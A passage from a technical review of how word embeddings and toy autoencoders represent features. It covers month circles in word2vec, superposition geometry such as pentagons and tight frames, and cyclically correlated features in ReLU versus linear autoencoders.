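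The relative change for the months also approaches zero as the vocabulary grows. Twelve words out of $N$ account for a length of only about $\sqrt{12/N}$ in an eigenvector that covers the entire vocabulary, but this shrinks more slowly than the angle, which falls as $1/N$. The theorem is most informative about the leading seasonal waves, whose eigenvalues are well separated. Among a thousand retained eigenvectors, many gaps between eigenvalues are narrow, and for these the experiment is better evidence than the bound.

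Further experiments support the role of seasonal words. The months again formed a circle when the matrix covered only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with no month-month co-occurrences. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. Karkada and colleagues also ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word's association with the months varied over the year, and drew helper words from the top 100. The reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helper words. Random words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

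In the exact theory, the circle follows from the symmetry of the months' own co-occurrences, but the ablation shows that the circle can form without them when enough of the remaining vocabulary is seasonal. Chiang and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that embeddings could still complete analogies after the removal of every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen".

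### Reading years and maps from a few modes

An embedding truncated to its slow waves can still hold the information it had before. One test is *linear decoding*, which predicts a coordinate, such as the number of a year, as a weighted sum of the embedding's components. Karkada and colleagues bounded the error of this prediction when the embedding keeps only its $r$ strongest modes and mode strength decreases with frequency. For words evenly spaced in $D$ dimensions, the squared error, relative to the squared size of the coordinates, falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$.

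For $D=1$, the law follows from the Fourier series of a straight line. On a ring that runs from −1 to 1, the coordinate $x$ rises steadily and then jumps back to −1. The sine wave of frequency $n$ in its Fourier series accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ of its squared norm.

| Slow waves kept | Dimensions $r$ | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 39% |
| 2 | 4 | 24% |
| 3 | 6 | 17% |
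| 10 | 20 | 6% |

After $R$ waves, the remaining fraction is about $6/(\pi^2R)$. Each wave takes two dimensions, so the squared error falls as $1/r$. On a two-dimensional map, the number of waves below a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency, so the squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt{r}$. Halving it then takes four times as many modes.

The strengths of the retained modes do not appear in this calculation, because the decoder can compensate for a weak mode with a larger weight. Linear decoding can therefore show that an embedding lacks a mode, but it cannot show that a mode has the wrong strength unless there is noise or a penalty on large weights. Measuring the strengths from the Gram matrix can reveal both problems.

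Karkada and colleagues tested the law on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted the decoder to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. Training error fell at the predicted rate as they added modes, although the proof assumes a ring and the years form a line. Training error reached zero at 60 modes, one for each training year. Test error peaked there, as often happens when a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. A penalty on the decoder's weights removed the peak. The law describes how much information the slow waves contain, but a decoder trained on few examples may do worse.

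Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical matrix for the 48 contiguous US states, in which similarity decreases exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Its leading modes vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings showed similar patterns, and low-dimensional embeddings reproduced them more faithfully than high-dimensional ones. The researchers propose the same explanation as for the months: many words carry geographical information, so the geographical modes have large eigenvalues and change little when the counts for individual states are disturbed. A wider embedding also adds weaker eigenvectors, which can reflect other associations of the states. The comparison of the maps is qualitative, so it does not establish a best width.

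To study analogies in word2vec, Karkada and colleagues (2025) compared the differences between the vectors of related words, such as "went" and "going", and checked whether pairs of the same kind had the same difference. A few leading eigenvectors accounted for most of the direction these differences shared. As the embedding gained dimensions, this direction at first became clearer relative to the variation between pairs, but later eigenvectors added mostly noise. The vector predicted for the fourth word of an analogy then pointed less closely towards the correct word. Accuracy still often remained high, because the other words had also moved further apart, leaving the correct word as the nearest candidate.

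## An autoencoder with independent sparse features

In word2vec, the months form a circle because of how words occur together in the text. The trained weights of the small autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition* also often have a very regular shape, such as a regular polygon, even though its features are independent and their statistics therefore do not favour any mode.

### Three fates of a feature

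The input is a list of $n$ numbers $x_i$, the features. Each feature is zero most of the time. With probability $p$, its *density*, it takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the input to $m$ numbers, with $m < n$, and the transpose of the same matrix reconstructs it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the embedding of feature $i$, and $G = W^\top W$ is the Gram matrix. Training minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x_i')^2$, where the importance $I_i$ is the weight on feature $i$'s error.

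After training, a feature can have its own dimension, at right angles to all other features, or it can overlap with other features. Its embedding can also be close to zero, in which case the model ignores it and outputs the feature's average value through the bias $b$.

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. The loss of the linear model behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i(1 - G_{ii})^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j G_{ij}^2 .$$

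The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises as they overlap. The linear model therefore keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest, whatever their density. A ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the error in feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(G_{ij} + b_j)$. Negative overlaps then cause no error, and a slightly negative bias also removes the error from small positive ones. Sparse features are rarely active together, so inputs with only one active feature dominate the loss.

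The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 a lower importance $I$. If the model ignores feature 2, the loss is $I$ times that feature's variance, or $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it places the two features in opposite directions with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active. Each error is then the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Opposite directions are better when

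$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I} .$$

For equally important features, this means a density below 0.57. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, the density must be below 0.16. At the boundary, the best embedding of feature 2 jumps from length 0 to length 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a phase change and reports the same sharp boundaries in trained networks.

With more features, the model moves gradually from separate to shared dimensions as density falls, starting with the less important features. In one experiment, the model had two dimensions for five features of different importance. At high density, the two most important features each had a dimension, and the model did not represent the other three. At a density of 0.2, the four most important features formed two opposed pairs. At 0.1, all five formed a pentagon.

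### Capacity and fourth moments

The paper measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself by its *feature dimensionality*:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2} = \frac{G_{ii}^2}{\sum_j G_{ij}^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension has $D_i = 1$, each member of an opposed pair has 1/2, and an ignored feature has 0. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each of which corresponds to a particular shape.

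Dividing $m$ by the total retained strength, $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, gives a simpler measure, the average number of dimensions per feature. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this average. This scaling does not change $D_i$.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call $D_i$ the feature's *capacity*. The capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, so the model has to divide a limited total among them. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must be equally useful to every feature that shares dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity between them would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if the benefit of more capacity is still above this common level at capacity 1, and the model ignores a feature if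 that benefit is below it even at capacity 0. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each addition of capacity helps more than the last, the best division gives features either a whole dimension or nothing.

Whether returns diminish depends on more than the covariance of the features. Scherlis and colleagues showed this for a different network, in which the hidden units square their inputs and the target is $\sum_i v_ix_i^2$, with importances $v_i$. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

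$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average of $x_i^4$, the *kurtosis*. At $\kappa = 3$, the value for a Gaussian, both sums have the factor 2. The loss is then twice the squared distance between $G$ and a diagonal matrix of importances. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. Above 3, errors in the lengths cost more than overlaps, so it can pay to accept overlaps in order to represent more features.

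Sparse features have high kurtosis because most of their variance comes from rare large values. If a feature is uniform around zero when active, its kurtosis is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when the density $p$ is below 0.6. The covariance matrix is the identity in every case, so a theory that uses only covariances cannot predict whether the network will truncate or overlap.

The formulas of Scherlis and colleagues also give the range of importance over which a feature shares dimensions. In an example with six features and three dimensions, five of the features have importance 1. At a density of 0.3, the sixth feature shares dimensions if its importance is between 0.53 and 1.56. At a density of 0.05, the range widens to between 0.09 and 2.30.

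The threshold of 3 holds for the quadratic network but not for the ReLU autoencoder. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with several activation functions and found the same broad pattern. When features were dense, each one got either a full dimension or none, and when they were sparse, they shared dimensions. But the autoencoder often left features at a capacity near 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, a feature had to share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Bereska and colleagues found no superposition in networks that they compressed and trained on algorithmic tasks, and they suggest that the inputs were not sparse enough.

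### Dropping rare features or overlapping them

Some features occur in language much more often than others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave the $i$-th most frequent feature a density proportional to $1/i^\alpha$ and trained a similar autoencoder with up to 100 dimensions for 1,000 features. The trained embeddings had lengths near either 0 or 1, so the features the model represented were easy to count.

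In *weak superposition*, the model represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and drops the rare ones. In *strong superposition*, it represents nearly all the features and lets them overlap. Liu and colleagues could switch between the two on the same data by changing the weight decay. Strong weight decay led to weak superposition, while little weight decay, or a negative version that pushes every embedding towards length one, led to strong superposition. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

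In weak superposition, the model truncates the modes by keeping the leading eigenvectors and dropping the rest. The covariance of independent features is diagonal, so when the densities differ, each eigenvector is a single feature. For rare features, the eigenvalue is nearly proportional to the density, so the most frequent features are the leading eigenvectors. In strong superposition, each of these modes has a retained strength near 1, although $G$ has rank $m$ and there are many more than $m$ features. We therefore can't conclude from a missing rare feature that the layer was too narrow for it, since a network of the same width might have kept the feature with less weight decay.

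The two regimes also respond differently to extra width. In weak superposition, the loss is roughly proportional to the summed densities of the dropped features. If $\alpha$ is above 1 and the model keeps exactly the $m$ most frequent features, this sum falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For $\alpha = 1.5$, doubling the width divides the loss by 1.4. In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps, and the typical squared overlap of many vectors in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition and roughly this scaling in four families of open language models. We cannot tell from the scaling alone whether related words overlap more than unrelated ones, because vectors in random directions also have squared overlaps of about $1/m$.

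### A pentagon without a ring

If all features are independent and equally frequent, their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so every pattern over the features is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A graph built from these covariances has no edges and its Laplacian is zero. No pattern is smoother than any other, so the spectral account gives no basis for predicting which patterns the autoencoder keeps.

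*Toy Models of Superposition* nevertheless found a regular pentagon for five such features in two dimensions, at a density of 0.05. This happens because the ReLU removes negative overlaps. On a pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with the two features 72 degrees away and a negative overlap with the other two. With no bias, an active feature of value $x$ therefore causes a squared error of $2 \times (0.31x)^2 = 0.19x^2$. Two opposed pairs cause no error among themselves but leave out the fifth feature. When one feature is active at a time, this omission causes a squared error of $x^2$ for one input in five, or $0.20x^2$ on average. The pentagon's error is slightly lower, and a negative bias reduces it further.

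If the features are numbered in order around the pentagon and their embeddings have length one, then $G_{ij} = \cos(2\pi(i-j)/5)$, and the retained strengths are as follows.

| Waves $k$ | Number of modes | Retained strength per mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

This looks exactly like an embedding that has kept the first harmonic of a ring and dropped the second, but the ring appeared only when we numbered the features by their positions. Training could have placed them in any order. In trained models, the strength differs slightly from 2.5 because the weights compensate for the bias.

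Suppose we number the features beforehand. Five numbered points can lie around a circle in twelve different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and all twelve have the same loss. For each order, the total strength of the $k=1$ pair equals the number of pairs of consecutive numbers, counting 5 and 1 as consecutive, that are neighbours on the pentagon. One order gives the maximum of 5, five orders give 3, five give 2, and one gives 0, which puts all the strength on the $k=2$ pair.

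A circle alone is therefore no evidence for the spectral account. The order of the points also has to match a graph fixed in advance, such as the cycle of calendar months. Twelve months can lie around a circle in almost 20 million orders, so the calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance.

When an autoencoder has many interchangeable features, the details of their overlaps can stop mattering. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) studied a version with separate weights for compression and reconstruction. The product of the two weight matrices determines how strongly each input feature affects each output. In a model with 512 features, the diagonal entries of this product were almost identical, at 1.29 ± 0.01, while the other entries resembled random noise around zero. The sum of many small overlaps is nearly Gaussian, so the loss depends on their overall size and hardly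 at all on which features overlap. Cowsik and colleagues also constructed weights by hand whose overlaps form a fractal pattern. These weights reached the same loss as the trained ones, so a pattern in the overlaps need not reflect anything in the data.

### Tight frames

The regular shapes arise because the autoencoder uses all its available capacity. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and densities from 0.01 to 1. In nearly all of them, the feature dimensionalities added up to almost exactly $m$, the maximum possible.

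They proved that when this total is reached, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of the $m \times m$ matrix $F = WW^\top$. The proof starts from

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{W_i^\top F W_i} \le W_i^\top F^{-1} W_i ,$$

which is an instance of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Summed over all features, the right-hand side equals the trace of $F^{-1}F$, which is $m$. If the dimensionalities also add up to $m$, each inequality has to be an equality, and this happens only if $W_i$ is an eigenvector of $F$.

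The features therefore divide into mutually orthogonal groups, one for each eigenvalue of $F$. Within a group, the matrices $W_iW_i^\top$ add up to a multiple of the identity, so the vectors form a *tight frame*, which means they cover all directions of their subspace evenly. Scherlis and colleagues had already shown that an embedding uses its full capacity only if it splits into blocks of this kind. For $n$ unit-length features in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvalue is $n/d$ and each feature has $D_i = d/n$.

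| Shape | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ | Strength of each kept mode | Modes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 | 5 |

The fractions do not always identify the shape. A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees, so both shapes have eight corners in three dimensions. The autoencoders form the antiprism.

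These are eigenspaces of the learned weights. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then $Wu$ is an eigenvector of $F$ with the same eigenvalue, so an eigenspace of $F$ corresponds to a set of patterns that the embedding keeps with equal strength. Every weight matrix has such patterns. The modes of a concept graph are eigenvectors of a different matrix, which comes from the data, and the theorem holds without any assumption about that matrix. Suppose five independent features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposed pair. $G$ then has eigenspaces with eigenvalues 1.5 and 2, but which three features form the triangle depends on the initial weights.

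Full use of capacity even conflicts with the strengths that the spectral account predicts for a ring. If all twelve months play the same role, the total capacity they use is

$$\sum_i D_i = \frac{\left(\sum_k r_k\right)^2}{\sum_k r_k^2},$$

where the sums on the right run over all modes. This equals the number of kept modes only if all of them have the same strength. Consider a four-dimensional embedding of the months with the first two harmonics at relative strengths 1 and 0.29, which are the values for an exponential similarity with $\sigma = 1$. It uses only 3.07 of its four dimensions. Every month has a component in both harmonics, so no month lies in a single eigenspace. If the months' capacities in a trained network did add up to four, its two harmonics would have to be equally strong. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed full use of capacity only in toy models, so their theorem does not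 rule out unequal harmonics in language models.

### Correlated pairs

When features are correlated, some modes have more variance than others. In the smallest example, two features $a$ and $b$ are always active at the same time, but their values are independent. Their covariance matrix has the eigenvalue $7p/12 - p^2/2$ for the sum $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $p/12$ for the difference $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. At a density of $p = 0.05$, the first eigenvalue is nearly seven times the second.

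With one dimension, the best of the simple arrangements gives both features the same direction. The model then outputs the average of $a$ and $b$ for each of them, with an expected loss of $p/12$. The loss would be $p/3 - p^2/4$ if the model ignored one feature, and $p/3$ if it used opposite directions, because both features are active whenever either is. The model therefore keeps the sum, which is the smooth mode, and drops the difference. For independent features of equal importance, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$ for a shared direction and $p^2/3$ for opposite directions, so opposite directions give a lower loss when the features are sparse.

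*Toy Models of Superposition* studied the trade-off between these strategies with six features in two dimensions. The features formed three pairs, and the members of each pair were always active together. The approximate density ranges were as follows.

| Density $p$ | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | A hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged into a single direction |
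| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

On a regular hexagon with embeddings of length one, a pair's sum has a retained strength of 1.5 and its difference 0.5. Merging the pair reduces the difference's strength to zero. As the features become less sparse, the autoencoder merges one pair after another and so keeps fewer of these differences, which are the jagged modes, even though the number of dimensions and the graph of correlated pairs stay the same.

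Correlated features lie close together only when dimensions are scarce. With two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the members of each pair were orthogonal, so their sum and difference had equal strength. In a larger model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, and most of the overlap was between the groups. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions. In a fairly wide layer, strongly related concepts can therefore be orthogonal while unrelated ones overlap, and a plot of the embeddings would not reveal the graph.

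The solution a network learns first can also be misleading, because the network may later replace it. The paper followed the training of six features in three dimensions, in two groups of three whose members were always active together. The network first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, and later a better nonlinear one. The final arrangement was an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other group and at right angles to the rest.

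The covariance matrix of these features has two leading patterns with equal eigenvalues. One, the shared pattern, gives all six features the same value, and the other gives the two groups opposite values. Three dimensions can represent both, but the octahedron keeps only the contrast between the groups, with a strength of 2. Subtracting the average embedding would hide the loss of the shared pattern, because it removes that pattern from any embedding. Longer training removed a leading mode in this autoencoder, whereas in the deep linear network it added the missing modes and left the strong ones in place. An early checkpoint of the autoencoder can therefore match the spectral account better than the finished network.

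Gradient descent does not always find the arrangement of features with the lowest loss. With five features in two dimensions, networks often settled in a worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each model several times and select the best result. When they made one feature about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the lowest-loss arrangement switched from a pentagon to two opposed pairs, with the sparser feature left out. Near the sparsity where this switch occurs, two training runs on the same data can keep different modes because they settled in different arrangements.

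## An autoencoder with cyclically correlated features

When features are independent, no graph links them, so an autoencoder's pentagons and opposed pairs come from sparsity and the ReLU alone. If the features are correlated around a ring, the spectral account predicts a circle, but the ReLU may still favour opposed pairs. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve such features and found circles or opposed pairs, depending on the width of the bottleneck.

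### Twelve months and a hidden date

Each training example is a list of twelve bits that indicate which months an imaginary document mentions. To generate a document, the researchers pick a month at random, convert it to an angle on the circle of the year and add a little Gaussian noise. The result is a hidden date $\theta$. Month $j$ sits at the angle $\varphi_j = 2\pi j/12$, and the log-odds that the document mentions it are

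$$\ell_j = \beta\cos(\theta - \varphi_j) + b .$$

A larger $\beta$ concentrates the mentions around the date, and a more negative $b$ makes them rarer. The twelve bits are independent given the date, so the months are correlated only because they share the date.

The default settings are $\beta = 5$, $b = -2$ and noise of 0.1 radians. If the date falls exactly on a month, the document mentions that month with 95% probability. The probability is 91% for each neighbouring month, 62% for months two steps away, 12% for months three steps away, and 0.1% for the opposite month. An average document mentions 4.3 of the twelve months, so these inputs are much less sparse than the toy inputs, which have a density of 0.05.

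Shifting all the months by one place leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so its eigenvectors are once again sine and cosine waves. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a document mentions the month $j$ steps from its date. Without the small angular noise, which hardly changes the result, the eigenvalue of wave $k$ is

$$\lambda_k = v + \frac{1}{12}\Bigl(\sum_j p_j\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}\Bigr)^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{12}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = 0.076,$$

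for $k \geq 1$. The term $v$ comes from drawing the bits independently and is the same for every wave. The constant mode has the eigenvalue $v$ alone, because the expected number of mentions is the same for every month of the year.

Prieto and colleagues describe the correlations as a rank-2 structure. The log-odds have exactly this structure, but converting them to probabilities adds higher-frequency waves, and the independent draws add variance to every mode. The $k=1$ pair accounts for 65% of the total variance and the $k=2$ pair for 12%.

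### A circle in narrow layers, pairs in wider ones

The experiment compares two autoencoders with tied weights, one linear and one with a ReLU at the output. The linear autoencoder learns the projection onto the top $m$ principal components for every width $m$, as theory predicts. The ReLU autoencoder follows the same circular pattern below six dimensions, arranges features in opposed pairs from six to ten, and gives every feature its own direction at twelve.

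Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment with correlations shaped like a figure of eight and like a sphere. For both shapes and the ring, the two autoencoders had similar Gram matrices in layers with two and three dimensions, but the matrices diverged in wider layers. The match on the ring with four and five dimensions is therefore probably only approximate.

### Which frequencies the pairs keep

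The paper's text does not state which months form the pairs or how much of each wave the embedding contains. The values below are calculated from the default settings and are not measurements reported in the paper.

Opposed months cause errors only when a document mentions both. Under the default settings, the probability that a document mentions two given months is 25% if they are neighbours, 1.5% if they are five steps apart, and 0.5% if they are six steps apart. The best pairing therefore places each month opposite the month six steps away, such as January opposite July. The rest of the calculation assumes that training finds this pairing and gives every embedding length one.

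With six dimensions, the Gram matrix is then $G = I - P$, where $P$ shifts every month by six places. The shift flips the sign of odd waves and leaves even ones unchanged, so the retained strength is again 2 for $k = 1$, 3 and 5, and 0 for all even $k$, including the constant.

A wider layer needs fewer pairs. With $m$ dimensions, $12-m$ pairs are enough, and the remaining $2m-12$ months can each have a dimension of their own. Averaged over the sine and cosine, the strength becomes

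$$r_k = 1 - (-1)^k\,\frac{12-m}{6}.$$

| Waves $k$ | Covariance eigenvalue | Linear, $m=6$ | ReLU, $m=6$ | ReLU, $m=8$ | ReLU, $m=10$ | Either, $m=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
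| 6 | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

With six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder drops the $k=2$ pair, which has more variance than any other except the circle. It keeps the $k=5$ pair, which has hardly any variance beyond the independent noise. Truncating the modes by frequency or by variance cannot produce this selection. In a wider layer, the even waves all return together, so the network never adds $k=2$ before $k=4$ or $k=6$. Prieto and colleagues have published their code, so one could check these strengths against trained weights.

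The linear autoencoder also departs slightly from the order of the calendar ring. The six smoothest non-constant modes of the ring are the pairs with $k=1$, 2 and 3, but under the default settings $k=4$ has slightly more variance than $k=3$ (0.087 compared with 0.082), so principal component analysis keeps $k=1$, 2 and 4. Other values of $\beta$ and $b$ could reverse this difference. This is still truncation, because the linear autoencoder keeps the modes with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix it fits.

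### How the ReLU recovers the missing waves

The ReLU autoencoder can reconstruct even waves although the embedding contains none. In the paired arrangement, the six hidden units hold the differences $x_j - x_{j+6}$ between opposite months. An even wave has the same value at opposite months, so its amount in the input depends only on the sums $x_j + x_{j+6}$. No linear function of the differences gives these sums. But because the features are bits, each sum equals the absolute value $|x_j - x_{j+6}|$ whenever at most one of the two months is present. A ReLU decoder can compute this absolute value from the positive and negative parts of the difference.

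To compare decoders, Prieto and colleagues use the coefficient of determination,

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error in feature } i}{\text{variance of feature } i},$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the average. In the paired arrangement, the ReLU decoder reaches an $R^2$ of 0.98 for every month. The best linear decoder reaches

$$R^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

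where $\rho$ is the correlation between opposite months. For independent features this gives 1/2, the limit that Shi and colleagues derived. Opposite months have a correlation of −0.53, which raises the limit to 0.77. With the linear autoencoder's own embedding, a linear decoder reaches 0.83.

A linear probe would therefore do slightly worse on the paired embedding than on the spectral one, even though the network reconstructs the months much better from the paired embedding. Retained strengths likewise describe what an embedding contains linearly. A strength of zero means that the network has dropped a wave from the embedding, but a later nonlinear layer may still be able to compute it.

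### Why the change comes at six dimensions

Representing all twelve months in opposed pairs takes at least six dimensions. In a narrower layer, some months would be unpaired, and each month that the network does not represent adds its full variance of 0.23 to the loss. The table compares the expected squared error, summed over the twelve months, of the linear autoencoder with that of an arrangement that has as many opposed pairs as fit, up to six.

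| Width $m$ | Top principal components, linear output | Opposed pairs, ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

With two to four dimensions, the principal components have a clearly lower error. At six, the pairs reduce the error by a factor of seven. The two are close at five dimensions, but the comparison slightly overstates the principal components' error because it leaves out the ReLU. Adding one to their output can only help, since it replaces negative values with zero and the true values are never negative. The calculation thus agrees with the widths at which the trained networks switched, but it considers only these two arrangements, and others might have a lower loss.

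The cyclic correlations make storing two features in opposite directions better than storing only one of them. If the features were independent and had the same density of 0.36, two opposed features without a bias would have an expected error of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for storing one feature and ignoring the other. With cyclic correlations, opposite months almost never occur together, and the error of a pair falls to 0.01. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that features that are rarely active together can share opposite directions with little error.

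The same correlations therefore favour a circle in a narrow layer and opposed pairs in a wider one. Both arrangements put opposite months, such as January and July, in opposite directions. Neighbouring months, such as January and February, point in similar directions on the circle but are at right angles in the pairs, where the calendar order between the pairs is lost.

### Interference that helps

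The circle works in a narrow layer because overlapping months help to reconstruct one another. In a tied autoencoder with output function $\sigma$, the reconstruction of feature $i$ is

$$\hat{x}_i = \sigma\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's embedding. The sum over the other features is the interference. For independent features it is only noise, but if the features are correlated, the others carry information about feature $i$, and the interference can add to the signal.

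The clearest case is a linear autoencoder whose inputs vary in at most $m$ dimensions. Projecting onto the principal components then reconstructs the input perfectly. If each feature is measured from its average, feature $i$ contributes $\lVert w_i\rVert^2\,x_i$ to its own reconstruction, and interference from the other features contributes the remaining $(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

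Suppose the inputs on the ring follow a pure wave with $k=1$ and the network has two dimensions. The projection's entries are $\tfrac16\cos(2\pi(i-j)/12)$, so each embedding has a squared length of 1/6. If the wave peaks in January, the January input supplies one sixth of January's reconstruction. February and December supply one eighth each. July supplies another sixth, because its input and its inner product with January are both negative. The eleven months other than January supply five sixths in total.

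Real inputs also vary outside the leading components, so the interference is only partly constructive. The rest of the interference can produce a positive output for an absent feature. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these false positives while the network still uses the constructive part.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish the mechanisms by the decoder a feature needs. A set of features is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and some decoder recovers every feature with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach this value, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear one can. With a tolerance of 0.05, the opposed months are in non-linear superposition, because the ReLU decoder reaches an $R^2$ of 0.98 and the best linear decoder reaches only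 0.77.

### Why weight decay favours the circle

The two arrangements also differ in the size of their weights. The squared norm of $W$ is the sum of the retained strengths. A projection onto $m$ components has $m$ strengths of 1, so its squared norm is $m$. ReLU filtering requires each feature's embedding to have a length of about one, since a shorter embedding would shrink the feature's own signal, so the squared norm for $d$ features is about $d$. Weight decay penalises the squared norm, so it favours the projection, and the advantage grows as the bottleneck narrows.

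On the ring with six dimensions, the squared norm is 6 for the projection and 12 for the pairs. If the training loss includes a penalty of $\mu$ times the squared norm, the projection's penalty is $6\mu$ smaller. Its reconstruction error is 0.41 higher, so its total loss is lower once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.07. The true threshold should be lower, because this comparison again leaves out the benefit of adding a ReLU to the projection.

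Weight decay also changes the strengths within each arrangement. In the linear autoencoder, each mode adds $\lambda_k(1-r_k)^2 + \mu r_k$ to the penalised loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r_k = 1 - \frac{\mu}{2\lambda_k},$$

or zero if this is negative. At $\mu = 0.1$, the strengths for $k = 1$, 2 and 4 are 0.94, 0.68 and 0.42. They were all equal without the penalty, but now they decrease with the eigenvalue, and above $\mu = 0.17$ the $k=4$ pair disappears although the layer has room for it. In the paired arrangement, weight decay shrinks $k=1$, 3 and 5 by the same factor. A moderate penalty thus helps the spectral account in two ways, since it makes the projection more attractive and gives stronger modes a larger share of the embedding.

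### Months in a bag of words

Prieto and colleagues built a larger version of the experiment from real text, which they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of these words appear. They used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The ReLU autoencoder had to reconstruct the list of words from far fewer dimensions.

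The months are cyclically correlated in these data. January, for instance, occurs more often with February and December than with August. The month inputs form a circle in their first two principal components, and so do the month embeddings in a network with 1,000 dimensions. The embeddings of "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" are both present, "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out, so the network does not wrongly report the word.

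A linear decoder recovered the months from this network with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and no two months were orthogonal, so the months satisfy the definition of linear superposition. The high $R^2$ also indicates that the embedding contains much more than the circle, because a linear decoder cannot restore a wave that the month embeddings lack, except as far as other words in the sample predict it. The two-dimensional plot shows the strongest pair of waves on top of weaker ones, and a third principal component of the months rises and falls around the circle. The month circle is therefore not evidence that this network lacks the fast waves.

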